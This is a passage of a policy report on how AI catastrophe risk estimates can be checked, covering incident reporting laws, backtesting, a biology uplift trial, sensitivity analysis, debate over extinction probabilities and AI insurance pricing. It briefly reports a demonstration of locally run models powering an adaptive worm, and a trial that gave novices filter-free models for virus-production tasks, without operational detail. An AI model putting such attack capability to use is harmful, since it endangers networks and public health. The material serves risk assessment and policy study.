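Matias and Zhang object that laws aimed at frontier developers miss much of the risk. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available AI models, running locally, could power a worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. They note that by early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. They favour criteria based on an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, with reporting duties along the whole supply chain.

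Their argument supports covering more companies. That would add to the cost, but they identify a gap that better reports from OpenAI or Anthropic cannot close. When somebody downloads an open model and runs it on their own computer, the developer has no log of the sessions. The RAISE Act partly recognises this problem. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), if an incident involves a model that an unaffiliated party has modified, the developer reporting it may describe the limits of its knowledge.

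Victims may be a better source of information about attacks that use such models. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents, whatever software the attacker used. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule was still awaiting White House review in November 2026. CISA has added details from MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack steps that SaferAI used to structure its cyber risk models, to its reporting form. Reports in that format could help replace expert guesses about how far attackers get, although victims will often be unable to tell whether the attacker used AI.

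## Can risk estimates built on these data be checked?

Analysts can check only parts of these risk estimates. They can compare estimates of common harms with recorded losses and test individual steps of rarer scenarios in experiments. Neither check works for the overall probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and some critics argue that governments should not base policy on such figures.

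### When outcomes are plentiful

Insurers can test a flood model against flood records. Suppose the model estimates a 1 per cent annual chance of flooding for each of 10,000 houses along many different rivers. If it is right, about 100 of them will flood in an average year, so it is wrong if 300 flood year after year. Insurers can also check whether houses rated at 5 per cent flood five times as often as those rated at 1 per cent.

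There is no record of AI catastrophes against which to check risk estimates. Suppose one model puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 a year and another at 1 in 10,000. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a probability of 90 per cent under the first model and 99.9 per cent under the second, so observing this would do little to show which model was more accurate. Waiting longer is a poor option because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the models are meant to help people avoid the outcomes that would validate them.

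### Backtesting on common harms

Backtesting compares a risk model's estimates for a past period with what happened. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly losses show no effect, analysts know the model needs a review.

A prediction can be tested only if it is narrow enough to be wrong. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' range for annual damage ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion, so losses of $20 million or $1 billion would both fit. Comparing actual losses with the ranges for all nine of SaferAI's cyber scenarios would be a better test. If the 90 per cent ranges are well calibrated, about eight of the nine should contain the actual losses. If only four did, the ranges would almost certainly be too narrow, although the scenarios share assumptions, so a single error could make several ranges miss.

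The recorded losses are uncertain too. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop warned that sources differ widely in their estimates of damage. If the police put losses at $50 million and a security company puts them at $400 million, whether a risk model passes the check could depend on which figure it is compared with.

OpenAI's comparison of forecast and actual misbehaviour in ChatGPT avoided this problem because the company could count the events itself. But accurate forecasts of common events are weak evidence that forecasts of rare ones will be accurate. A risk model that predicts phishing losses well could still be badly wrong about sabotage of an electricity network, which involves different attackers, targets and steps.

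### The vanishing baseline

To estimate how much damage AI adds, an analyst has to know how much there would be without it. This baseline becomes harder to observe as attackers adopt AI. Suppose a type of fraud cost $100 million a year before criminals used AI and costs $150 million now. AI added $50 million if losses would otherwise have stayed the same, but only $10 million if they would have grown to $140 million anyway.

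Incident records seldom help separate the two cases. Jackson and colleagues note that portals for tracking software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. Comparing criminals who use AI with those who do not could also mislead, since the two groups may differ in skill. Jackson and colleagues conclude that controlled studies with recruited participants may eventually be the only way to measure uplift.

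Even in a study, keeping AI away from the control group takes effort. In a 2025 laboratory trial, the organisers blocked chatbots on participants' devices and on the network, yet 4 of the 76 people in the control group reported sometimes using AI tools to study. Ordinary web searches are also a problem because Google now builds AI into every search, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

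### Testing one number in a laboratory

That trial shows how to check one number in a risk model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

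Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent range of 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent.

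The participants with AI did make more progress. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored, and 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the control group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they planned.

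The trial can still rule out some assumptions. For example, Halstead and Righetti's estimate of epidemic risk starts from a hypothetical 10-point rise in undergraduates' success at making a virus. In the trial, the 95 per cent range for AI's effect on the rate of completing the core sequence ran from roughly 10 points lower to 7 points higher. This is evidence against a 10-point rise from the AI of mid-2025, at least for these tasks and within eight weeks, but it does not show what newer models would do.

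The trial also tested expert judgement, the main source of numbers for current risk models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the median forecaster expected 12 per cent of the control group and 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed. The second figure was about five times too high. Benchmark results had suggested a large effect. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

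The measured uplift was much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. An analyst who used that figure for laboratory work would assume about three times the uplift that Hong and colleagues estimated. A trial is therefore most useful when its tasks closely match the step in the risk model that it is used to estimate.

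No trial can test the last step, from laboratory skill to an epidemic. The forecasters judged that if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. Their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, so some of them may have moved towards the group rather than responding to the results.

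### Finding the assumptions that matter

An analyst can do a sensitivity analysis without data on outcomes, by changing one input at a time and seeing how much the result changes. SaferAI's baseline estimate of ransomware damage is $102 million a year. Varying the number of gangs across its range of 1 to 40 changes the estimate from about $10 million to $410 million, while varying the number of attempts per gang from 75 to 500 changes it from $38 million to $255 million. A better count of gangs would therefore narrow the estimate more than a better count of attempts.

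Jackson and colleagues also suggest using Shapley values, which divide the variation in a result among the inputs. If the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers, the model is internally consistent, but it could still be wrong. Sensitivity analysis cannot reveal a missing step, such as police shutting down a gang, because the analyst can vary only the inputs in the model.

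Analysts can also build several models with different structures and compare the results. Where the results differ, the comparison shows which assumptions affect the estimate most. Agreement is reassuring only if the models use different evidence, since two models that use the same benchmark will share its errors. Weather forecasters give more weight to models that have predicted well in the past. Models of AI catastrophes have no such record, so analysts would have to weight them by judgement.

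### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, argues that forecasts of human extinction from AI have no sound basis. Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government action. Forecasts of extinction from AI therefore rely on personal judgement, which varies enormously.

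In a 2022 tournament, forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among people with strong forecasting records. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more.

Forecasters' records on short-term questions might show which of them to trust. One measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

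Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such scores can expose someone who exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same answers but rounds anything below 1 per cent up to 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1, it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first would get the better Brier score. With another common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million.

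This conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large partly because only 1 question in 100 in their example has a true probability below 1 per cent. A test of only unlikely events would need far fewer questions. By the rule of three, if a forecaster gives 300 unrelated events a 1 per cent chance each and none of them happens, the forecasts are probably too high. But the same test would need 3 million events for forecasts of 1 in a million.

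Their other objection to track records, which is harder to answer, is that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI catastrophes because the two have so little in common. But they accept that forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, can be useful. Risk modellers could score experts' forecasts of next year's benchmark results or the number of ransomware attacks, then give more weight to the best forecasters when estimating those inputs to their models.

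The essay's objection is about extinction, so it applies much less to an estimate of phishing losses, where every step leading to a loss has happened many times. Biological risk lies in between, because researchers can measure only some of the steps leading to harm.

### Deciding without a reliable probability

One reply is that governments have to decide anyway, and every decision implies some view of the risk. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would prevent an accident that would cost $5 billion. It is worth buying if the accident's annual probability is above

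$10 million / $5 billion = 0.2 per cent

If credible estimates run from 0.01 to 1 per cent, they do not settle whether to adopt the safeguard. If the safeguard cost only $100,000, the threshold for adopting it would be 0.002 per cent, which is below all of these estimates, so everyone who holds one would support it. An analyst can therefore sometimes give clear advice without knowing the probability.

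Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that suit a range of estimates, but they add that a policy should be helpful even if the risk is negligible. That would exclude the $100,000 safeguard unless it had some other benefit. They set this strict condition because a government has to justify burdensome restrictions to the people who bear them. A commenter on their essay asked why policies should not also have to be helpful if the risk is high, and questioned the essay's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. The second criticism is fair, since that claim is itself an uncertain judgement about the same risk.

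Another reply is that explicit numbers show where people disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may have very different probabilities in mind, and Murray and colleagues argue that estimates worded this way are hard to prove wrong. Breaking an estimate into steps can show that the experts agree on an attacker's chance of success but not on the number of attackers. As the tournament showed, however, revealing a disagreement does not settle it, and the experts still need evidence that both sides accept.

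Rankings of safeguards may also be more reliable than totals. Ziosi and colleagues describe ranking efforts to reduce risk as one of the benefits of risk management, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that models can agree on a ranking even when their damage estimates differ greatly. An invented example shows when this works. Safeguard A halves phishing losses, and safeguard B cuts ransomware losses by 40 per cent:

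| Model | Phishing losses | Ransomware losses | Saved by A | Saved by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million | $40 million |
| 2 | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $400 million |
| 3 | $50 million | $200 million | $25 million | $80 million |

The estimates from Models 1 and 2 differ tenfold, but both models rank A above B because the error affects both kinds of loss equally. Model 3 ranks B above A because it splits losses differently between phishing and ransomware. A ranking can therefore stay the same despite an error in the overall scale, but an error in the relative size of the scenarios may change it.

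### Missing scenarios, false precision and gaming

No model covers every scenario. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that many current totals may therefore be lower bounds, which are less suitable for showing that a system is safe. But a total may not be a lower bound if the model overestimates the scenarios it includes. Suppose a model estimates that its scenarios cost $900 million a year when they really cost $300 million, and the scenarios it omits cost another $300 million. The true total is $600 million, which is less than the model's estimate. SaferAI's cyber models could overestimate risk in this way because they assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI's abilities.

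A detailed model can also look more accurate than it is. Each extra step requires another number, and if the data are poor, the extra detail mostly adds error. The model as a whole may be wrong too. Suppose it puts the annual risk of a disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it omits something important and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, almost all of it from the chance that the model is wrong.

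Publishing ranges instead of single figures helps, but readers may still misinterpret them. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15 per cent. Many specialists would find that probability alarmingly high.

Measures can also become less informative once consequences depend on them. A duty to report near misses may discourage developers from looking for them, and extra rules above a certain benchmark score would give developers a reason to score just below it. Keeping test questions secret makes this harder. A regulator could also compare several measures, since lowering all of them without reducing the risk is harder than lowering one.

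### Insurance as a practical test

Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have a strong reason to check their figures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, examines how they could cover AI agents. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this market. The company wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile, so it built one index of incidents and another of usage. It set each data series to 1 in 2023, or in the first year with usable data, and averaged them:

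| Index | Data series | Value in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Reports in the AI Incident Database; OpenAI's content-moderation figures; Anthropic's account bans and child-safety reports; lawsuits | 3.8 |
| Usage | Users of Gemini and ChatGPT; ChatGPT messages; text processed by AI models; business spending on access to models, counted twice | 19.3 |
| Incidents relative to usage | First index divided by the second | 0.20 |

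Incidents roughly doubled each year while usage more than quadrupled, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80 per cent. To see whether one source was responsible, the company recalculated the ratio without each series in turn, and the fall ranged from 69 to 89 per cent. When it removed two series at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception relied only on the companies' disclosures, which had little data for 2023.

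These checks show that the result does not depend on one source, but they cannot detect a bias that several sources share. If the share of incidents that becomes public had fallen to a fifth of its earlier level, the ratio would have dropped by 80 per cent even if safety had not improved. The growth in underreporting suspected in the paper would have this kind of effect. The paper also acknowledges that the incident index mixes actual harm with attempts that companies blocked, that most of the usage data concern consumers rather than businesses, and that three years of data are too few to establish a trend.

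Only one comparison uses incident and usage data from the same company. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about 12 per cent. OpenAI may have become better at detecting violations, which would hide some of the improvement. Even so, this comparison supports the claim that AI is becoming safer per use much more weakly than the others do.

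A lower incident rate might not mean lower losses either. The paper contrasts a 2022 case, in which Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, with recent lawsuits over deaths that could each settle for millions of dollars. If incidents per use fell by 80 per cent while the average loss per incident rose fivefold, the expected loss per use would stay the same.

With so little loss data, the paper advises insurers to estimate each part of the price separately. Tests under realistic conditions can give a rough failure rate, and red-teaming can indicate how bad a failure could get. The cost of similar incidents without AI can help to estimate the average loss, and the model's developer could supply data on usage. Suppose tests find 1 costly failure per 100,000 sessions, the customer runs a million sessions a year, and an average failure costs $5,000. The expected loss is

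1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × $5,000 = $50,000 a year

The insurer might add 20 per cent because one faulty foundation model could cause losses for many customers at once. If it also wants a quarter of the premium as its margin, it would charge $60,000 / 0.75 = $80,000. It would then adjust the price for the customer's industry and safeguards, and repeat the tests as the system changes.

Insurers check their prices against later claims by tracking their loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums. In American cyber insurance, the gap in loss ratio between the best and worst quartiles of large insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. AI insurers could get similar feedback on common failures within a few years.

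Insurers mostly deal with rare disasters by limiting how much they can lose. They can cap payouts or exclude certain causes, such as a failure at the company that supplies the foundation model. The paper predicts that private insurers will offer almost no cover for AI disasters costing more than $50 billion. It proposes government guarantees, insurance pools owned by AI developers, and bonds whose investors lose money if a disaster occurs. Governments and investors would then have to price the risks whose estimates are hardest to check.
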